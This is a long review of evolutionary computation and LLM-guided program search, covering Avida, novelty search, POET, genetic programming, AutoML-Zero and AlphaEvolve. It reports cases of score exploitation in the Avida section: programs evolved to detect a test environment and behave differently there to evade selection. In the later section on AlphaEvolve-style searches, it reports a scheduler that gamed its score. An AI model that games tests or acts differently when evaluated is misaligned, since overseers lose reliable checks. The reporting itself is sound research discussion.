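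Schedules that kept returning to low obstacles did better. In the best one, obstacle height rose and fell every 50 generations, over a range that widened when the population was doing well and narrowed when it wasn't. With this schedule, 20% of runs succeeded completely.

Stanton then used a river-crossing task, in which a creature had to build a crossing out of stones, and later a version in which it had to physically push an object. Creatures evolved that combined walking, finding their way and choosing what to do next. But the body was fixed, and Stanton had designed the controller with separate parts for planning and movement.

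### Avida and the EQU function

The clearest experiment on partial credit evolved computer programs instead of bodies. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. Copying introduced random errors. Each population had room for 3,600 programs, and every new one replaced a neighbour or its own parent.

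Programs competed for processor time and could gain more by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. Harder functions multiplied a program's share of time by more, from 2 for the simplest, such as NOT, to 32 for the hardest, EQU (short for "equals"). EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. A program got no extra time for a function unless all 32 bits were right. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1, and EQU takes at least five NANDs. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

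They ran the experiment with different rewards and kept everything else the same:

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU each tried about 21 million different programs, compared with 12 million for those with all nine rewards. But there are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of the original length, so trying a few million more makes no practical difference.

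EQU evolved from the simpler functions. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced step by step, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. The single mutation that completed EQU built on more than two dozen earlier ones. No particular simpler function was necessary, since each was missing from the parent of at least one of the 23 successful programs.

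Some of the steps reduced fitness. Just before EQU appeared in this population, a mutation destroyed the NAND function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so the harmful mutation had been necessary. A rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected it.

This partial credit differs from that in the guessing game, where each score measured distance from the hidden answer. Avida rewarded programs for other tasks that were useful in themselves and happened to share parts with EQU, but not for being close to EQU. One possible answer to the question of how to score half a concept, then, is that it needs no score of its own if its parts are already useful for something else.

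Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had biased the experiment by rewarding simpler functions on which EQU could build. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such intermediate functions. This is a fair answer for biology, where the question was whether complex features can evolve by small steps. It doesn't settle the engineering question, because the researchers knew which nine functions to reward and could rank them by difficulty, and nobody has such a list for an unknown concept.

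### Surprising solutions and exploited scores

Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes contains good evidence that evolutionary programs can find solutions their authors did not put in. In one case, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to have a gait ready for any injury, so they searched for ways to walk with each foot on the ground for various fractions of the time. They assumed walking with all six feet off the ground was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

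Charles Ofria, one of the Avida researchers, wanted to study populations that could not evolve to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The population soon sped up anyway, because programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received the test environment's inputs and copied quickly in the main environment. When Ofria changed the test inputs to match those in the main environment, programs evolved that performed their rewarded tasks only at random, so some passed the test by chance and sped up later.

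No one designed the elbow gait or the programs that stopped copying during the test. The same evolutionary process produced both, and the gait was a success and the programs a failure only because of what the experimenters wanted. Evolution can exploit any flaw in the score, and a test of thinking would be much harder to write than a test of copying speed.

### Why runs level off

Runs stop improving for several reasons, which need different remedies. One is that the simulation rewards no further abilities. The Avida population that Lenski and colleagues traced performed all nine rewarded functions by the end. Similarly, a creature that Sims scored on swimming speed gains nothing from abilities that don't help it swim faster.

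A population can also get stuck on a mediocre solution when every small change makes it worse. Its members become too similar for crossover to produce much that is new. When body and controller evolve together, a better body may score badly at first because its controller is suited to the old one. In 2018, Nick Cheney and colleagues temporarily protected creatures with new bodies from competition so that their controllers had time to adapt, which led to better walkers.

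Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried a more radical remedy, novelty search, which ignores the goal. It scores each candidate by how different its behaviour is from what the search has already seen:

novelty = average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours so far.

Their best-known test used a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. A search that scored robots by their closeness to the exit reached it in only 3 of 40 runs, because robots kept collecting in the dead ends. Novelty search, which defined behaviour as the robot's final position, succeeded in 39 of 40.

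The maze's walls helped, however, because they limited where a robot could end up, so a search for new places eventually had to reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could reach new places by wandering off in any direction, and novelty search nearly always failed. The experimenter also has to decide which differences in behaviour count as new. If only the robot's average speed had counted, the search would not have favoured robots for exploring the maze.

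### Evolving the world as well

Opponents that also evolve can keep presenting a population with new challenges. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes a version of Avida with parasites. A parasite infects a host by performing the same logic function that the host uses to take in resources, then takes some of the host's processor time. A host can escape by using a function that the parasite lacks, so hosts benefit from harder functions as parasites acquire the easier ones.

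POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, makes the landscape evolve instead. The agents are two-legged walkers in a side-view world with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. The algorithm begins with easy ground and one walker, then repeats four steps:

1. Mutate the existing landscapes, for example by widening a gap.
2. Keep new landscapes that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, preferring those least like earlier ones.
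3. Train a separate walker on each landscape.
4. Try the walkers on one another's landscapes, and replace the local walker if a visitor does better.

The last step gives the method much of its power. One walker on flat ground moved in a crouch and had stopped improving. A copy moved to a landscape with stumps, where crouching didn't work, learned to walk upright. Back on flat ground, it did better than the original.

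Wang and colleagues took difficult landscapes that POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on them with the same learning algorithm. These walkers got stuck, often because they stopped in front of an obstacle to avoid falling. The researchers also tried a fairer comparison, training walkers on a series of landscapes that progressed directly from flat ground to the target, with as much computing as POET had used. This failed on the hardest landscapes. The useful stepping stones weren't on the direct route, so a sensible planned syllabus would have missed them. POET thus produced automatically much of what Lessin and colleagues had to write by hand, although only within landscapes that its designers could describe with a few numbers.

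### Has anything achieved open-ended evolution?

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new and more complex forms without levelling off. Whether any artificial system has achieved it depends on how one measures it. In 2020, Wang and colleagues counted the landscapes that were both new and eventually solved. The original POET produced them more slowly after about 20,000 rounds, while an improved version with a richer way of describing landscapes was still producing them after 60,000. All of the new landscapes, however, were uneven ground to walk across.

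An older measure, from Mark Bedau and Norman Packard, tracks how long each component of the genotype persists and compares this with a shadow population in which survival is random. Components that last much longer than expected by chance are presumably useful. If new useful components keep appearing without limit, evolution counts as unbounded.

Alastair Channon's Geb passes this test. Its creatures have evolving neural networks and move around a grid, fight and reproduce without any fitness function. In 2019, Channon reported that the complexity of the most complex creature kept rising as long as both the world and the maximum size of the networks grew. But it rose only with the logarithm of whichever limit was lower. Raising that limit from a thousand to a million would add about as much complexity as raising it from a million to a billion. This growth is open-ended by the stated measure,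 but far too slow to reach anything like a human mind.

More recent work hasn't removed the difficulty. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues used a network trained on images and captions to measure how much a simulation keeps changing, by comparing each new frame with the most similar earlier one. Searching simple grid worlds this way found some that kept producing new patterns, but new patterns are not necessarily more capable. In 2026, Kumar and colleagues had a language model propose changes to small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. Over many rounds, the programs performed better against human-written opponents they had not faced. Programs from independent runs also came to behave more alike, which suggests that the runs were approaching a general-purpose strategy rather than producing an endless supply of new ones.

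### The method or the worlds?

Several of these experiments kept the search method fixed and changed only the scoring or the sequence of tasks. Avida went from no successes to 23 when the rewards changed. Novelty search used the same evolutionary algorithm as the search that got stuck near the exit, and POET trained its walkers in the same way as the direct runs that failed. The earlier failures were therefore due to the scoring or the task sequence rather than to variation and selection.

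The simulated worlds also gave creatures little reason to think. A ten-second swimming test doesn't reward long-term memory, and a bare plain contains nothing to explain. Sims's creatures therefore aren't evidence that selection doesn't produce concepts, because concepts would have been useless to them. The runs also used little computation. Sims's machine could have done at most about 10^14 operations in a three-hour run, while Cotra estimates 10^41 for the evolution of animal brains.

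But the simulated worlds don't fully explain these limits, because improving the worlds is part of the problem. Each improvement raised the limit, but evolution then reached another, and people usually had to design the next improvement. More computing may not be enough either. If complexity grows as slowly in other systems as it does in Geb, a billion times more computing would add only a modest amount, though one system is weak evidence for a general law.

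The creatures showed limited transfer and combination. A Sussex robot that had evolved to approach a still target could follow a moving one, and Avida programs reused parts of simple functions to perform a harder one without anyone specifying how. None showed a concept it could apply across unfamiliar situations. A fair test would need a world where such concepts increase fitness and where their parts are useful before the whole is complete, as the simpler functions were in Avida. Nobody has yet built such a world and run it at a large scale.

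## Evolving programs and learning algorithms

The programs that evolved in Avida did simple logic on strings of bits. Genetic programming evolves computer programs for practical jobs. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (2010), the computer scientist John Koza argues that virtually every problem in AI can be restated as a search for a program. If he is right, evolution could in principle find a program that contains an abstract concept, or one that learns concepts for itself.

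### Exchanging branches

Genetic programming usually represents a program as a tree. Koza (1997), in *Genetic Programming*, gives an example with two small formulas:

```
        +                        ×
      /   \                    /   \
    ×       −                ×       +
   / \     / \              / \     / \
0.234 Z   X  0.789         Z   Y   Y   ×
                                      / \
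                                  0.314  Z
```

The first tree computes 0.234*Z* + (*X* − 0.789), and the other computes *ZY* × (*Y* + 0.314*Z*). Crossover picks a random point in each tree and swaps everything below it. If it picks the × in the first tree and the lower + in the other, the offspring are

(*Y* + 0.314*Z*) + (*X* − 0.789) and *ZY* × 0.234*Z*.

Swapping whole branches always gives a program that runs, as long as every operation accepts any value that another might produce. Koza therefore makes division by zero return an arbitrary number instead of an error. Swapping random stretches of ordinary program text would mostly produce programs with unmatched brackets, which would not run.

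A run starts with thousands or millions of random trees. The computer runs each tree on a set of test inputs and scores it, typically by adding up the gaps between the tree's outputs and the correct ones. A tree whose outputs are nearly right therefore scores better than one whose outputs are far off.

### Subroutines that evolve

In the early 1990s Koza added automatically defined functions to genetic programming. Each candidate program has a main branch and one or more branches that define subroutines the main branch can call. A subroutine takes inputs, so the main branch can use it several times on different values. Subroutines are not scored separately, and evolution determines whether the main branch uses them at all.

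Parity shows the benefit. The program must report whether an even number of its inputs are 1, using only basic logic operations. A subroutine that reports whether two bits differ makes this much easier: the program can apply it to the first two bits, then to that answer and the third bit, and so on. Without subroutines, evolution has to build the same arrangement again wherever the program needs it. In his 1994 experiments, Koza estimated how many programs a search had to test for a 99% chance of success:

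| Number of inputs | Without subroutines | With subroutines |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 384,000 | 176,000 |
| 5 | 6,528,000 | 464,000 |
| 6 | 70,176,000 | 1,344,000 |

The saving grows from about twofold to about fiftyfold. Koza also found that solutions were usually shorter with subroutines, but that subroutines didn't help on very easy problems. Cao and Yang's measure of a useful concept would predict this, since a definition adds length and has to shorten other things enough to make up for it.

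An evolved subroutine is the closest thing to an abstraction in genetic programming. It applies to different inputs, and the program can combine it with other parts or with itself. But it is evolved for one task, for which the experimenter already has all the right answers. The next run normally starts from new random programs, so the subroutine isn't carried over. At first the experimenter had to decide the number of subroutines and how many inputs each took. From 1995 those numbers could evolve as well, through mutations that copied, added or deleted subroutines, much as genes duplicate in nature.

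### Evolved inventions

By 2010 Koza had listed 76 results of genetic programming that he called human-competitive. A result qualified if it met any of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention, deserving publication as new science, or performing competitively in a contest with people or their programs. This standard is uneven, since the list includes both new quantum algorithms and a football program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at RoboCup 1998.

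The patents are better evidence. In 29 cases the evolved design infringed an existing patent or did the same job as the patented device, usually in a different way. Two more results, both concerning controllers (devices that hold a quantity such as temperature or speed steady), were new enough to patent. The run that produced them took nearly 29 days on a 1,000-node machine.

In one case the goal was to match a lens system patented in 1940. Each candidate was a list of surfaces and materials in the format that optical engineers use. The best design in the random first generation was a single lens that roughly focused the light. The final design had four lenses, met the specification and infringed the patent. The experimenters supplied the requirements and a simulator of light passing through glass, but not the arrangement of lenses. Search can therefore produce things that a patent office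 would count as inventions, at least where a simulator can measure how well they work, but there is no such simulator for scientific explanations.

### Why don't people evolve software?

On 1 April 2016 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy posted that Google was laying off programmers because software would now evolve by itself. Several journalists asked for interviews. He then looked for an explanation of why this was only a joke, found no definitive one, and wrote his own. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, imagines what Darwin might have predicted if he had known about computers:

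- Simulated evolution would produce things about as complex as natural evolution does.
- Researchers would leave the simulations running indefinitely, because interesting results would keep coming.
- Educated people would know the longest-running simulation, and even schoolchildren would know the most complex digital organism.

All three were false in 2018. The last is a poor test, since fame depends on much more than complexity, but the other two failures are consistent with the levelling-off in simulated creatures.

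Yampolskiy's main claim was that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counted software as non-trivial if it would take an experienced programmer at least an hour to write. To show how far short the field fell, he cited AI Programmer, a 2017 system that took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by some stray characters, and about 6 million to evolve one that printed "I love all humans".

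He considered six explanations:

| Explanation | Yampolskiy's assessment |
|---|---|
| Researchers programmed it badly | Highly unlikely, given thousands of them |
| The algorithms don't represent real evolution | Then critics should write ones that do |
| The simulated worlds are too simple | Doubtful, since the internet and online virtual worlds are complex |
| Computers are too slow or have too little memory | Very likely |
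| Software is unsuited to evolution | Possible |
| Darwin's theory is wrong or incomplete | An extraordinary claim, to consider only after ruling out the rest |

He dismissed the third too quickly. A complicated world helps only if it rewards the right abilities in small enough steps, and in an online virtual world a program gains nothing from nearly being able to sort a list. Evolution in Avida went from failing to succeeding when only the rewards were changed.

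The fifth explanation is that random edits easily break code. Take a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to 10 by repeating a step while a counter is below 11. If an edit changes "below" to "above", the step never runs, and if it deletes the instruction that increases the counter, the program never stops. Neither version is any closer to a useful program than random code is, whereas many single-letter changes in DNA leave the resulting protein unchanged. Crossover has a similar problem, because a branch that was useful in one program may be useless in another. Yampolskiy quotes a 2009 review by John Woodward and Ruibin Bai, who found that evolved programs in the literature contained at most two nested loops.

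How much brittleness matters depends on the programming language. With Koza's trees and Avida's instructions, most edited programs still run, if badly, so selection can act on differences in their performance. Brittleness is therefore a strong objection to randomly editing ordinary code, but a weaker one to evolving programs in general.

Yampolskiy blamed both a lack of computing power and a space of programs so large and discontinuous that small improvements don't lead to a solution. Faster computers would fix the first problem, but they would not by themselves create a path of small improvements. He concluded that genetic programming was unlikely to produce general intelligence, and that general intelligence, once it existed, might be used to evolve software.

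In systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes the edits to a program. Because the model has learned from a vast amount of working code, its edits break programs much less often than random changes do. These systems have produced programs that would take an expert far longer than an hour to write, so it is no longer true that people don't evolve non-trivial software. The stricter claim that people don't evolve such software from scratch is harder to dismiss, because these searches usually start from a working program and the language model learned from human programmers.

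### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), the most ambitious attempt to start from scratch, used evolution to search for machine learning algorithms. Each candidate algorithm had three parts. Setup ran once, Predict took an example and produced an answer, and Learn then received the correct answer and could change the program's memory. The instructions came from a list of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding, multiplying a matrix by a vector and taking a sine. The list excluded derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

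In the main experiments all three parts began empty. The search then repeated one cycle:

1. Remove the oldest algorithm in the population.
2. Pick a few others at random, usually ten, and copy the best of them.
3. Usually mutate the copy, by adding or deleting an instruction, changing one of its details, or replacing a whole part with random instructions.

Each algorithm's score was its typical accuracy on new examples after training on several small tasks. Each processor core handled 2,000 to 10,000 candidates a second, and the largest experiments used 10,000 processes. At those rates, a five-day run would cover roughly 9 to 43 trillion candidates, though the software recognised many as duplicates and didn't test them again.

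Good algorithms were extremely rare. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in 10 million matched a standard method, although the researchers had restricted the search to the necessary operations. Evolution was about five times as efficient as random search on that task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. This counts against Yampolskiy's suggestion that genetic programming improves with more computing much as random search does.

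The best-known result is the rediscovery of backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight in a layered network contributed to the error. Real and colleagues evolved programs to imitate small neural networks, using data the networks had labelled. When there was only one network to imitate, the evolved program contained that network's weights. With 100 different networks, no fixed set of weights would work for all of them, so evolution produced code that learned the weights from examples. The code passed the error back through the second layer to adjust the first, although it adjusted the second layer only approximately. However, the researchers had allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs, and had set the length of each part of the program to fit a known solution.

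Their main experiment is fairer evidence. It used nearly the full list of operations, and the programs could vary in length and had to tell apart pairs of image categories. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved algorithm beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs not used in the search. The best one scored 84.1% on the final test, against 82.2% for the hand-designed network, and also did slightly better on three other image collections. It used techniques that researchers already knew. It computed its gradient correctly without being given derivatives, added noise to its inputs, scaled every gradient to the same length, and pooled its weights from throughout training.

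Evolution also adapted the algorithms to the amount of training data. Real and colleagues started populations from the rediscovered network and gave some of them only 80 training examples. In 8 of 30 runs, the algorithms began adding noise inside the network, a common way to avoid memorising a small dataset. This happened in none of the 30 runs with 800 examples.

The designers still contributed a lot. They divided learning into three parts, fed in one example at a time, supplied matrices and chose the tasks. Real and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the search. The language had no loops, for example, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. The researchers also had to analyze the evolved code by hand to understand it and to make it work well on new tasks.

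### What the critics made of it

Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020) collected objections from Jonathan Bartlett, a programmer and philosopher, and Eric Holloway, who co-wrote a paper on the limits of evolutionary algorithms. The site's publisher, the Walter Bradley Center, is committed to the view that humans are exceptional. Bartlett invoked the no-free-lunch theorems, but these don't prevent a search from doing well on real-world problems.

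A real risk for evolutionary search is that useful programs may be too far apart for small edits to connect them. Holloway's comparison of evolution to a word ladder, in which you change one letter at a time and every step must be a word, illustrates this. CAT becomes DOG by way of COT and COG, but no such route connects TRANSMUTATION to PERAMBULATION. The comparison makes evolution look harder than it is, because evolution has no particular destination and mutations in AutoML-Zero could lengthen a program as well as change it.

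Holloway also held that optimising a score can never yield a fundamental insight, only tweaks and quick hacks. Backpropagation was an important insight when people found it, and here a search for higher scores found most of it. This is a weak counterexample because the search used a narrow set of operations. The less restricted runs provide a better one because they also produced gradients, although for a simpler network. Holloway's claim is better supported on novelty, since AutoML-Zero found no major technique that was new to the field.

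### A learning rule found by gradients

A later project at Google DeepMind, published in *Nature* by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), did find a new learning method that competes with the best human designs. Reinforcement learning needs a rule for turning rewards into changes in behaviour, which experts normally write as equations. The DeepMind group instead used a neural network, which *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) describes as a teacher. The network takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input, and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards.

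The teacher starts with random weights, so its first lessons are useless. Many agents learn from it, each in its own game, and the program measures how well they do. The program then uses calculus to work backwards through the agents' learning, finds how each of the teacher's weights affected their performance, and adjusts the weights accordingly.

The search used gradients rather than evolution. It involved a population of agents, but no mutation, crossover or breeding from the better ones. The result therefore supports the view that machines can discover how to learn, but it isn't evidence for evolutionary algorithms. The teacher received a signal for each weight, whereas each evolved program in AutoML-Zero received only a score. However, the new rule is harder to read because it is a network rather than a short program.

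The rule matched or beat leading human-designed rules on several demanding sets of games, including some not used to discover it. Rules discovered with more varied games worked better. Some of the agents' predictions had no meaning fixed in advance. Oh and colleagues found that these came to carry information about large rewards ahead and about how varied the agent's future choices would be. This is a modest case of a system developing a useful quantity that nobody had defined for it, though people still chose the games and the rewards.

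Discovering the rule took about 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. When Gaspard trained small agents on six games for 4 million steps each, DQN, a method from 2015, beat the new rule on four of them. These agents were much smaller than those used in the discovery and had far less experience, so the test shows only that the rule's advantage depends on the conditions.

### AI-generating algorithms

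The AI researcher Jeff Clune, who helped to develop POET, wants to automate the whole process. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts two routes to general intelligence. On the manual route, researchers invent the components one by one and then work out how to combine them. He lists dozens of components, from memory systems to methods of exploration, and expects the combining to be extraordinarily hard. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which starts simple and learns how to produce general intelligence. It would have three parts:

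- **Architectures:** a search for the structure of the networks.
- **Learning algorithms:** a search for the rules by which they learn, as in AutoML-Zero.
- **Environments:** the automatic creation of worlds and tasks that teach them something, as POET does with its landscapes.

Clune thinks this route will probably produce general intelligence first, though he is very uncertain, and he gives several reasons. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs by hand, then designed the features and let machines learn how to use them, and after 2012 found that learning everything worked best. He expects machine learning's own methods to shift from hand-designed to learned in the same way. An automated search can also use additional computing power as soon as it becomes available. Finally, he says this is the only approach we can be certain works, because Darwinian evolution has already produced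 minds.

That certainty goes too far, since natural evolution may have succeeded by luck and a simplified version may not work. Clune recognises that a full copy would take too much computation, and calls it an open question how to capture what mattered in evolution with less.

Language models have also weakened the contrast between the routes. People designed their basic architecture and training methods but didn't have to build each mental ability separately. Many abilities came from training one general kind of network on a lot of text. This fits Clune's view that learning replaces hand design, but it also shows that machines can acquire many abilities without first discovering their own architecture or learning rules.

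Work on evolving learning algorithms has advanced the most since 2019, and much of it now combines evolution with language models. In *RLDISCOVER*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite five components of working reinforcement learning programs, first separately and then together. Average scores rose on all 26 combinations of task and starting algorithm. The searches repeatedly found similar changes, such as making the programs less sensitive to extreme errors.

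Some of the gains are weaker than they look. On a task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, the average score rose 141-fold, but three runs of the same evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. When Li and colleagues started from stronger public versions of one algorithm, the median gain fell from about 40% to 2.6%. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that bans the standard mechanisms of existing methods, with the aim of finding rules less like them. After tuning, the rules it found were competitive on several common tests.

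Clune considered environments the hardest of the three parts. *DiscoGen* (2026) presents a generator that can produce billions of different tasks in which an AI system has to devise a learning algorithm. These tasks could be used to train systems that do AI research, but they are all machine learning tasks.

Gaspard came closer to generating worlds from nothing, using random neural networks to determine how each game responded to actions and what it rewarded. After screening out games in which learning didn't help, Gaspard trained a teacher like DeepMind's on sixteen of the rest. It taught new agents better than an untrained teacher did on all 26 test games, including six designed by people, such as *Breakout* and a lunar landing game, but it did worse than DQN on those six. A system can therefore learn something about how to learn from random worlds. However, this was a single small run,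 and its games offered little practice in planning far ahead because they lasted only 128 steps and gave a reward at every step.

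## Evolutionary search guided by language models

A language model can write the edits to evolving programs while the rest of the search remains an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Researchers can therefore test how much of the success comes from the model and how much from variation and selection.

### FunSearch

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch and used it on the cap set problem. The problem concerns a grid of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three in a line, where lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and nobody knew how large a cap set could be.

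The researchers wrote a fixed program that builds a set one point at a time, always adding the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. Only the function that assigns the priorities evolves, and at the start it gives every point the same one. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Choose one of several separate populations, called islands, and draw two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
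2. Show both to a language model, labelled version 0 and version 1 in order of score, and have it write version 2.
3. Run the new program. Discard it if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set. Otherwise its score is the size of the set.
4. Store it on the island. From time to time, clear the worse half of the islands and restart each from a top program on one of the others.

The islands keep one early success from taking over the search. With about a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496.

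The result was a short program, so people could read it. On a related problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the evolved function treated the coordinates symmetrically, in four groups of three. They then searched only among sets with that kind of symmetry and improved the result further. The score had rewarded only size, so the symmetry was a by-product, and it was the researchers who saw that it could be reused.

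### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 or 20 lines. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe a successor that evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines. It needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Its prompts can include earlier programs with their scores, written advice and research papers. The model writes its changes as edits, each giving a passage of code to find and its replacement. A fast model makes most of the proposals, and a stronger model occasionally adds better ones.

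The user must supply a starting program, which can be very crude, and a verifier that returns one or more scores. The programs can construct the answer directly, but Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, usually had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for it. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow call to the language model can then start a low-compute search through millions of candidates. Programs that search broadly tend to score best early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments tend to do better later.

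### Edits from a model that has read code

AutoML-Zero's largest runs could go through trillions of candidates, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. A language model needs fewer because it can make several changes that work together. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the model edits a program that trains a network to classify images. It adds three blocks to the network's original three and switches to a training method that discourages large weights, so that the bigger network doesn't memorise its data. Random mutation would hardly ever make both changes at once.

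A language model is also more likely to propose the kinds of program that people write, which is a strong inductive bias. Georgiev and colleagues illustrate why this helps, using the problem of finding a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. A search that adds and removes single links can get stuck at one of a huge number of mediocre networks. The best network, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has a short description in code, while most of the mediocre ones probably don't. Genetic programming also searches among programs, so it shares some of this advantage.

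The quality of the model matters more on harder problems. On a fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times more per word, so the cheap model cost less overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

### What the searches have found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4×4 case. Other methods had already reached 48 or fewer, but they assume that *a* × *b* equals *b* × *a*. This assumption fails when the entries are themselves matrices, so those methods can't break a large matrix multiplication into smaller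 ones. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't need the assumption, and it works for complex numbers.

The gain is small. Multiplying large *n*×*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.807 operations with repeated use of the 49-step method, and about *n*^2.793 with the 48-step method. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods by gradient descent, rather than editing the methods directly. The winning program needed 15 mutations, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

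Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one, one more than the previous record. Google also uses programs that AlphaEvolve produced. One schedules work in the company's data centres and recovers 0.7% of their computing capacity, and another cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

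Georgiev, Tao and colleagues later tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in some. In a few experiments, AlphaEvolve was given good answers only for small sizes of a problem and had to write a program that worked for every size. It generalised better when it was given fewer of these answers. The AI system Deep Think proved one formula found this way, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

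*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenEvolve, a free system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to search for grids with as many 1s as possible in which no three rows and three columns cross only at 1s. In three open cases, OpenEvolve found grids that reach the upper limit mathematicians had already proved, which settles those cases: 116 ones for 11 rows and 21 columns, 121 for 11 by 22, and 132 for 12 by 22. It also gave lower bounds for 41 other cases. These are weaker evidence of skill because nobody seems to have published bounds for those cases, and OpenEvolve matched only four of the seven known answers that the researchers tried. Each case cost less than $30.

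Each program produced two grids. The first had to obey the rule and was scored by its number of 1s. The second could break the rule and earned partial credit, up to half a point, for breaking it less often than a random grid would.

### Does the evolutionary loop matter?

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without its evolutionary loop by repeatedly giving the model the same starting program. Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the work, reports that results became much worse. Other researchers have since compared evolution with the simpler method of generating many independent programs with the model and keeping the best.

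In *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues tested independent sampling on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. It matched AlphaEvolve on two and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a free system, on eight. The researchers suggest that some of the credit belongs to the people who formulated the problems in a way that makes them easy to search.

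The comparison also depends on whether one counts attempts or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, point out that an evolutionary prompt has to include earlier programs, so each attempt uses about six times as many tokens as an independent one. They analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks and gave independent sampling the same number of tokens. Evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and in one of those 12 sampling did slightly better. In the other three combinations, evolution led by 23 to 28%.

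All three were on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think evolution does well there because a good arrangement can be improved repeatedly. The margins probably understate evolution's advantage, since the evolutionary runs were still improving at the cut-off while independent sampling had nearly stopped improving.

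They also found that a program for scheduling 300 database transactions had scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. Once they excluded such programs, evolution's lead on that task fell to between 2 and 4%.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 searches of 100 rounds each, using four systems on 16 tasks, and had a language model classify every edit. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Edits that changed the program's structure, made it more efficient or added an outside software library were much rarer but more likely to raise the score. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier.

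They also took programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using an ordinary optimiser with 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program from the whole run. So the later rounds were mostly an inefficient way of adjusting numbers. The earlier rounds may still have mattered, because they produced the programs that were tuned.

### Should the model reason like a scientist?

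*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) organises a language model's repeated attempts around the scientific method instead of evolution. In each round, the model states a hypothesis, predicts a score, writes code, tests it and explains any difference from the prediction. When progress stalls, a second agent suggests a new way of looking at the problem.

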